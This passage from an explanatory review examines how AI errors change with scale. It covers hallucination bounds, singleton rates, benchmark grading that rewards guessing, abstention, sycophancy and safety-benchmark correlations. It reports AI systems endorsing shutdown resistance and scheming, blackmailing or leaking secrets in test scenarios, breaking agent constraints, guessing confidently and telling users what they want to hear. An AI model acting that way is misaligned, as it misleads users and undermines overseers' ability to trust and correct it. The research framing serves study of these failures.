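In their third case study, Held and colleagues examined models' descriptions of themselves. They used yes-or-no questions that Anthropic had produced with the help of a language model, each testing for a worrying attitude such as wanting to avoid being shut down. They sorted 28 sets of these questions into five clusters and measured the average probability that a model assigned to the risky answer.

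As compute grew, models became more likely to endorse statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication, such as wanting more computing power, popularity or AI allies. Their endorsement of scheming, which covers deceiving people and secretly gaining power, barely changed. Endorsement of incorrigibility, which covers resisting shutdown and human oversight, also barely changed in the models trained on Common Pile, and it fell in the others. The largest change in either category was a fall of 0.39 percentage points in incorrigibility for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 0.8 points over the whole range.

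This is weak evidence about the conduct of current AI systems. All 255 models were very small base models without post-training. By the usual approximation, Chinchilla used nearly 6,000 times as much training compute as the largest of them. And when a base model gives a high probability to "yes" on a question about whether it wants more power, it has only predicted a likely answer. The study did not give the models any chance to seek power or deceive someone. It does show that a single "risk" score would have averaged together tendencies that were moving in different directions.

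### Which individual mistakes survive growth

When an error rate falls steadily with scale, a larger model might fail only on questions the smaller one also got wrong, or it might make new mistakes. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, tested this with image classifiers small enough for cheap, low-power chips. They trained 90 networks of 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. In the simpler of their two designs, accuracy rose from 41.7% for the smallest network to 75.3% for the largest, which had 4.7 million parameters.

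The paper measures the overlap between two networks' mistakes as the number of images both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. For the smallest and largest networks of the simpler design, the overlap was 0.35. It would have been 0.42 if the large network had failed only on images the small one also got wrong, and 0.21 if their mistakes had been unrelated. The paper calls this a substantial change in which images the networks misclassify.

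The overlap looks less dramatic when converted into numbers of images. On the 10,000 test images, the small network made about 5,830 mistakes and the large one about 2,470. An overlap of 0.35 means that they shared about 2,150. The large network therefore corrected most of the small one's mistakes and made about 320 new ones, so about 87% of its mistakes were shared with the small network.

Growth didn't necessarily cause those new mistakes, because networks of the same size also make different mistakes. Two of the smallest networks, which differed only in their random starting point, had an overlap of 0.70, so each failed on about 1,000 images that the other got right. Size still clearly affected which mistakes networks made, since networks of different designs but similar size made more similar mistakes than networks of the same design but very different sizes.

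In the same experiment, whether the hardest or the easiest classes improved more depends on the measure. Accuracy rose from 10.2% to 52.6% on the five hardest classes and from 78.3% to 94.0% on the five easiest, so the hardest gained far more in percentage points. But their error rate fell by only about 47%, from 89.8% to 47.4%, while that of the easiest fell by 72%, from 21.7% to 6.0%. The hardest classes had about four times the error rate of the easiest in the smallest network and about eight times in the largest, so the gap widened by the definition that Held and colleagues use.

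These were image classifiers, tested on one dataset and far smaller than any chatbot, so the exact overlap is weak evidence about language models. But larger language models also get some questions wrong that smaller ones get right. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and attributed this to how the prompts led them to answer rather than to missing ability. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reported that larger models begin a response with fewer false claims, but that their error rate rises more steeply as the response goes on.

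### Whether safety errors shrink with capability

Few researchers can train hundreds of models to measure how each kind of error responds to scale. They can instead score existing models on general ability and on the error in question, then calculate the correlation. If more capable models almost always do better on a safety test, further progress in general ability will probably reduce the errors that the test measures. If the correlation is near zero, greater capability alone is unlikely to reduce them.

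*Safetywashing* (2024) applied this method to dozens of models and a wide range of AI safety benchmarks, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both general capability and training compute. The paper mainly warned that developers could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which it called "safetywashing". It proposed that safety research should concentrate on goals that are measurably separate from general capability.

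Later studies suggest that the answer depends on which score is used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores, but for accuracy on the safe records alone the correlation was only 0.16. More capable models tended to be better overall, but not much better at avoiding false alarms.

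*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found a similar split in agents that operate a phone. Across eight models, performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.91 with producing a relevant action at a risky moment, but only at 0.24 with choosing safely once the model had produced one. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. If the test had counted any harmless outcome as safe, models that failed to act would have been counted as safe too.

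Correlations can also change as researchers add models. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between accuracy on R-Judge's safe records and refusal to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They also tested whether models would avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among models from 2024 and 2025, more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The estimated link between R-Judge scores and good behaviour in these scenarios also weakened, from 0.41 across 18 models to 0.23 across 25.

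Comparing models within the same product family removes some differences between developers, but these comparisons don't show a steady improvement in safety either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke the rules less often in five families and more often in four, with the largest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points). *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, scores models separately on capability and avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Neither study can separate the effect of scale from that of post-training.

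*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) instead gives each risk its own exponent. Using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, Canale measured the training compute needed to reduce each kind of failure to a fixed level. For false answers, the compute needed was proportional to N^(−0.05), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about the same amount. For risky statements about the model's own attitudes, the exponent was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. The estimate for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to establish whether the compute needed grows more slowly than model size. These exponents describe the compute needed to correct an error, not how often the error occurs, and they apply to one method of fine-tuning and to questions with two possible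 answers. For false answers and risky statements, the compute needed also rose more steeply among the larger models than over the whole range, so the fitted exponents may underestimate what models beyond 72 billion parameters would need.

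## Errors about facts that rarely appear in training data

The quantization model predicts that models learn rare facts late. Some facts that people ask about don't appear in the training text at all. A model without search can't recall these, whatever its size, but it can still hallucinate, which means confidently stating a plausible falsehood.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical account of these errors. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The argument derives a minimum error rate for a base model whose training text contains no falsehoods. Mistakes in the text would probably raise that rate.

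### From writing an answer to judging one

A model that writes only valid answers must somehow distinguish them from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues formalize this by turning any language model into a classifier that labels responses as valid or invalid.

Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of responses in each. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a response it generates belongs to E. The classifier takes a test in which half the responses come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid, and the other half are random picks from E. It accepts a response if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Its error rate on this test is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

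err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- **Rejecting a valid response.** Let m be the share of training text that the classifier rejects. This text makes up m/2 of the test. The model generates rejected responses with a probability of at least m − δ. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least m − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors.

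Adding the two parts gives the theorem. When the model answers questions, |V| and |E| count the valid and wrong answers to a single question.

The bound can be very tight, as in this example about birthdays. Suppose every question asks for the birthday of someone the model has never read about, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies all the valid responses and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 0.5. With one valid date, 364 wrong ones and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

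The term δ is the difference between the share of training text that the classifier accepts and the share of the model's output that it accepts. Pretraining tends to make this difference small. If the model gives the accepted responses too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor and scaling down the rest would lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so δ is zero wherever the loss is at a minimum. Post-training optimizes for other objectives and can leave a model poorly calibrated.

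A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ, because the training text often contains an answer where the model gives none. The theorem therefore proves only that a calibrated model must hallucinate when it can't distinguish valid answers from errors.

### Counting the facts that appear once

Calculating a number from the theorem requires a value for err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues estimate it for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern lets a model work out one from the others. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed set. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know".

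If the training text never gives the answer to a question, the classifier can do no better than chance on it. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating the missing answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The trained model can't depend on them, so the classifier is wrong half the time on average. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least roughly the probability that the answer to a new question is missing from the training text. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

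Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass from the sample itself. If one training example is removed and its fact appears nowhere in the rest, that fact is a singleton, meaning it appears exactly once. Repeating this for every example shows how often one more example would have brought an unseen fact. The resulting estimate is the singleton rate, sr, the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N.

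For arbitrary facts, the theorem becomes

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unlucky sample. The constants are the same in the 2025 and 2026 versions. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where |E| is now the largest number of wrong answers.

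The table works out both limits for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0.

| Training examples, N | Allowance for an unlucky sample | Minimum error rate | Error rate that a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | None (the bound is negative) | 24.1% or less |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% or less |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 15.3% | 20.4% or less |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% or less |

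With 100 million examples, the model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ. With 100,000, the theorem gives no useful bound. Each example is a question with its answer, so a dataset with billions of tokens could still contain too few examples to give a useful bound on errors about birthdays.

The calibrated model in the proof has memorized every fact in its training text, including the singletons, which appear only once. All its errors concern facts that never appeared. The singletons matter only because they indicate how many other facts are missing, so the theorem does not imply that models forget them. The 20% is a share of questions, not of people, so a celebrity whose birthday comes up often counts for more than someone with a single obituary.

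Most country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound therefore sets no minimum error rate for them, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong.

### What more training data does

More examples reduce the missing mass, at a speed that depends on how unevenly text covers different facts. Suppose there is an endless list of facts, and the k-th most popular one comes up with probability C/k^s, where C is a constant and s is greater than 1. The missing mass follows in three steps:

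1. After N examples, a fact has probably appeared if its expected number of appearances, NC/k^s, is above 1. This is true up to a rank K of about (CN)^(1/s).
2. The facts beyond rank K have a combined probability of about C/((s − 1)K^(s−1)).
3. Since K grows as N^(1/s), this combined probability falls as N^(−(s−1)/s).

With s = 1.5, the missing mass falls as N^(−1/3). A more exact calculation, which allows for chance near the cutoff, gives about 0.94/N^(1/3), or 0.94% after a million examples and 0.094% after a billion. The quantization model has the same data exponent if s = 1 + a.

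| Exponent, s | Missing mass falls as | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | N^(−0.50) | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | N^(−0.33) | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.23 | N^(−0.19) | About 220,000 times as much |

The last exponent comes from *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often 65,026 concepts appear in a database of scholarly work. If other facts follow a similar pattern, errors about missing facts fall slowly and have no floor.

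The missing mass has a floor when new facts keep appearing. People are born, teams play matches and local councils hold meetings, and much of this is written down only once or not at all. Suppose that 2% of questions concern facts too new or too private to appear in any training text, and the rest follow the power law with s = 1.5. Going from a million to a billion examples then lowers the missing mass from about 2.9% to 2.1%, and no amount of data lowers it below 2%. Newer text fills some of the gaps but also adds new facts that appear only once. Smith and colleagues assume that extra papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones, though they did not test this. With search, only unpublished facts still contribute to the floor.

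### Tests of the singleton prediction

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction by controlling the singleton rate. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose materials with given properties. They defined a singleton as a combination of chemical elements that appeared in only one training example, and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100%. They tested gpt-oss-20b on materials from the same database that it had not seen in training. As the singleton rate rose, the model proposed more formulas that were absent from its training data. The number of these formulas that were wrong increased, as the theory predicts, but so did the number that were right.

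The original theory does not account for the correct proposals, because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Chemistry has patterns that make some guesses much more likely to be true than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues extend the theory by adding a "frontier" of plausible guesses. If each guess on the frontier has an even chance of being true, a model will average one discovery for every hallucination there. Their count of wrong answers may be too high, because they accepted only the exact formula in the database, and another formula might have met the same requirements.

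They also tested the role of calibration by training on the same examples three or five times instead of once. This didn't change the singleton rate of the original data, but calibration error now rose with the singleton rate, and a higher singleton rate no longer led to more discoveries.

In an earlier study, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link with hallucination more directly. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated facts that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

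Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, and lower singleton rates again went with fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced the hallucination rate of one model, T5-Small, by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stopped improving but didn't fall. The repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it was less likely to generate facts it had barely learned. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

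Miscalibration can also increase hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeated the bigram experiment with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model. This caused miscalibration, which led to more hallucination. Both results fit the theorem because it sets only a minimum error rate. Poor calibration makes a lower error rate possible but does not guarantee it.

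These experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, and they did not try to test the inequality itself. Their test is not fully independent, since they thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions and list two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match Kalai's and Vempala's. In both studies of language models, the singleton rate describes a small fine-tuning set of similar facts, not web-scale pretraining text.

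### Five causes of error

Missing facts are one of five reasons Kalai and colleagues give for why a model might fail to tell valid answers from errors. All five are familiar from research on classifiers.

| Cause | Example | What could remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts | The birthday of someone missing from the training text | Text that states the fact, or search |
| Poor model | Counting the letters in a word | A model better suited to the task, or longer reasoning |
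| Computational hardness | Decrypting a message without the key | The key |
| Distribution shift | Asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier | Training on more questions of that type |
| Bad data | A conspiracy theory that the training text repeats | Cleaner text, or post-training that corrects it |

More text of the same kind helps with the first cause, but it may not help with the others. A model that is too simple can keep making errors however much text it is trained on. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, for example, predicted each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and likewise "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only two endings, the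 model is wrong at least half the time, even with unlimited text, and only a model that uses more of the preceding words can do better.

Letter counting is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The task is awkward for language models because they receive words as tokens, not as individual letters. DEEPSEEK might be split into D, EEP, SEE and K.

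Both models had access to the word's spelling, so the error did not come from a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that R1 was the better model for the task. Scaling to 600 billion parameters had not removed the error, but training a model to reason and giving it more test-time compute did.

A poor model may also explain some errors that seem to come from missing facts. Models often invent scholarly references, even though a real paper usually appears many times, for instance on its authors' web pages and in the reference lists of later papers. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because the network stores publication titles less reliably than a database would.

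### How model size affects the recall of rare facts

The singleton theorem holds for a model of any size, including one with a perfect memory. Real models also fail to recall some facts that were in their training text, but larger models do so much less often.

Storage capacity is one limit on how many facts a model can learn. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of this capacity. One study found that a network could hold about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. Another study put the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

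A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, enough to specify one of 365 dates. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 16 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else, roughly twice the number of people alive. Lack of repetition is probably a bigger obstacle to learning birthdays than lack of space, since few people's birthdays appear 1,000 times in any collection of text. But a general model has to store far more than birthdays. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

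Smith and colleagues measured recall of exactly the kind of fact that puzzled Kalai and colleagues. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the results fitted an S-shaped curve:

quality = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for how much the training text covers it. Together, they explained 60% of the variation in quality. In this formula, multiplying the number of parameters by 10 improves recall as much as multiplying the number of works by about 1,600.

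The main advantage of larger models was that they also recalled less famous work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those recalled by Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book listed with different publication years.

The gap between common and rare topics was still large for the largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, although the constants they report give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Scores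 also differed by up to 0.23 between models of the same size that were trained differently, so increasing size isn't the only way to improve them.

The study has a conflict of interest because Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four authors ran the validation, in which 94.4% of the service's ratings matched those of human reviewers and the service accepted no invented references.

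Li tested 201 models on 1,400 questions about facts such as the year an institution opened or a scientist's field of research. He sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty by giving them to six reference models of increasing ability. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy rose across 93 open models with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Gain in percentage points |
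|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 |
| 7 | None of the six | 2.2 |

Gains were small in the first tier because most models already answered correctly, and in the last two because hardly any did. GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% of tier 6 questions correctly, so high scores are possible there despite the tier's nearly flat line. On tier 7, the best models reached 22% to 28%, though Li attributes part of this to lucky guesses. Some of the link between model size and accuracy also comes from how Li selected the questions. He discarded about 15% of candidates because a stronger reference model got them wrong after a weaker one had got them right.

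Better training methods have not replaced size for this kind of knowledge. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models of a given size gained 0.13 percentage points of accuracy a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain would have been about 1.29 points a month if factual recall had improved as quickly as performance on general benchmarks. Using more test-time compute for extended reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without it, but made no difference on the rarest facts.

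Li's scores count a refusal the same as a wrong answer, which makes successive models harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li thinks the later version scored lower mainly because it declined to answer more often, and that it probably hadn't lost much knowledge.

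## Errors that training and grading reward

Most benchmarks, like Li's test, give no credit for a refusal, so admitting ignorance can only lower a model's score. Scale reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but it doesn't discourage guessing at the rest. If grading or training rewards an error, a stronger model may even make that error more skilfully.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

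If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores best by always answering. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. In the birthday example of Kalai and colleagues, guessing a thousand unseen birthdays earns about three points and produces about 997 false statements.

If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score for answering with confidence p is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so the model should abstain when its confidence is below that level. The table shows the expected score for answering at four levels of confidence.

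| Penalty for a wrong answer, L | Abstaining wins below | 30% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Scale affects the first row only by increasing the model's knowledge. A model that has learned the answers to half the questions on a test, and guesses at the rest with a 10% success rate, would get 45% of the test wrong. A bigger model that has learned 90% of the answers and guesses equally well would get only 9% wrong, but it would still guess at every remaining question instead of saying it doesn't know.

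Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing some false statements could earn 5 or 6.

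Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that makes more errors, as it does with two of OpenAI's small models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them. If each correct answer earned one point, a penalty of 0.09 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was wrong 76.7% of the time and o4-mini 79.3%. GPT-5-mini had made fewer errors because it abstained, and its factual knowledge was about the same as o4-mini's.

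### What happened when researchers stated the penalty

In the same *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether ordinary grading discourages developers from adopting a fix for hallucination. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of early 2026. With this fix, a model answered each question twice, then checked whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

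The table shows the results when the questions did not mention how wrong answers would be scored. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right answers, without → with the fix | Wrong answers, without → with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
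| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The fix removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also withheld some right answers, which lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. Stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 per question, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the fix raised them further, to 0.30 and 0.26. When the stated penalty was zero, the researchers changed the fix so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Accuracy then rose by one or two points instead of falling. Even without the fix, the instruction to guess raised Claude's accuracy from 37% to 46%.

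Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They usually abstained more as the penalty grew, but without the fix, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

This experiment changed only prompts and scoring, so it shows which technique scores best under a given rule but does not show that leaderboards caused the models to guess. That claim assumes, reasonably, that developers choose data and training methods partly to raise benchmark scores. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users also rarely say how serious a mistake would be. A model that abstains well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may therefore still misjudge whether to answer an ordinary request.

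### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" has an unusual denominator. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong overall.

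The next table combines results from October and November 2026. The rates for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from these rates and the firm's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra follows from its second place on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

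| Model and effort setting | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 65–79% | 59% | about 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | about 48% | 4% | about 2% |

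Which of these models is best depends on the penalty for an error. With a one-point penalty, Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Argon 46. With a three-point penalty, Opus falls to about 13 and Argon to about 42.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, so it is a form of test-time compute. It can change the rate considerably. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. The table compares Google's models at "high" with the others at "max", and these settings may not use the same amount of compute.

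The rate also depends on the questions. In September, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% and GPT-6 Astra's at 51%. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Argon's rate fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's only fell to 50%. Developers' own figures can differ even more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and later 2%. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis are clearly measuring different things.

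### Scale or training choices?

Scale can't easily explain a spread from 4% to 59% among strong models. The developers don't disclose the sizes of these models, but comparisons of models with similar knowledge point to training choices. Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 56% and 55% of the questions correctly on an earlier version of the test. Yet the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google had evidently changed how the model responds when it doesn't know an answer, while leaving its knowledge almost the same.

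Very small models can also have low rates. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%. A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score 0%, but it does show that a model doesn't have to be large to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that deciding when to abstain can even be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline any question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer a particular question.

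The hallucination rate can also rise as a model's knowledge grows, even if it gives no more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If its successor correctly answers 30 of the questions that the first model declined, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate is 10/20, or 50%, although it gives the same number of wrong answers. This may explain part of Claude Fable 5.2's high rate. The last column of the table is more useful to someone who relies on a model's answers. The hallucination rate is better for judging whether a model recognises which questions it can't answer.

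### Questions that have no answer

Some questions, like the earlier one about the capital of Georgia, are too vague to answer reliably without more information. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, without giving any context. Claude suggested "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters. ChatGPT and DeepSeek also invented expansions, and none of the three asked for context. Users will always ask some questions like this, so grading by accuracy alone will always reward some guessing.

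*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models for this kind of failure, using 20 datasets containing questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A likely reason is that such training usually rewards correct final answers to solvable problems, so a model gets no reward for pointing out that a problem can't be solved. A carefully written instruction improved abstention but did not eliminate the failures. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the large differences between Artificial Analysis' results for newer models suggest that developers can do much better when they train for abstention.

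Right-or-wrong grading can reward a model for abstaining when it should, if the answer key lists abstention as correct. In BBQ, a test of social bias, some questions describe two people near a crime scene and ask which one is guilty, with no evidence against either. The correct option is that nobody can tell, and a model that names one of them loses the mark.

### Agreeing with the user

Like guessing, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) can raise a model's score during training. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The assistant then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

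Early studies found that scale made sycophancy worse. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) prefaced questions with a short biography of a user with a certain view. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the answer matching the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. Many of these questions had no agreed answer, so matching the user was not always an error. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* by testing models on obviously false sums. The models usually rejected such a sum when asked about it neutrally, but often accepted it when the user claimed to agree with it. They also found that sycophancy on questions of opinion increased with size in models of up to 540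 billion parameters.

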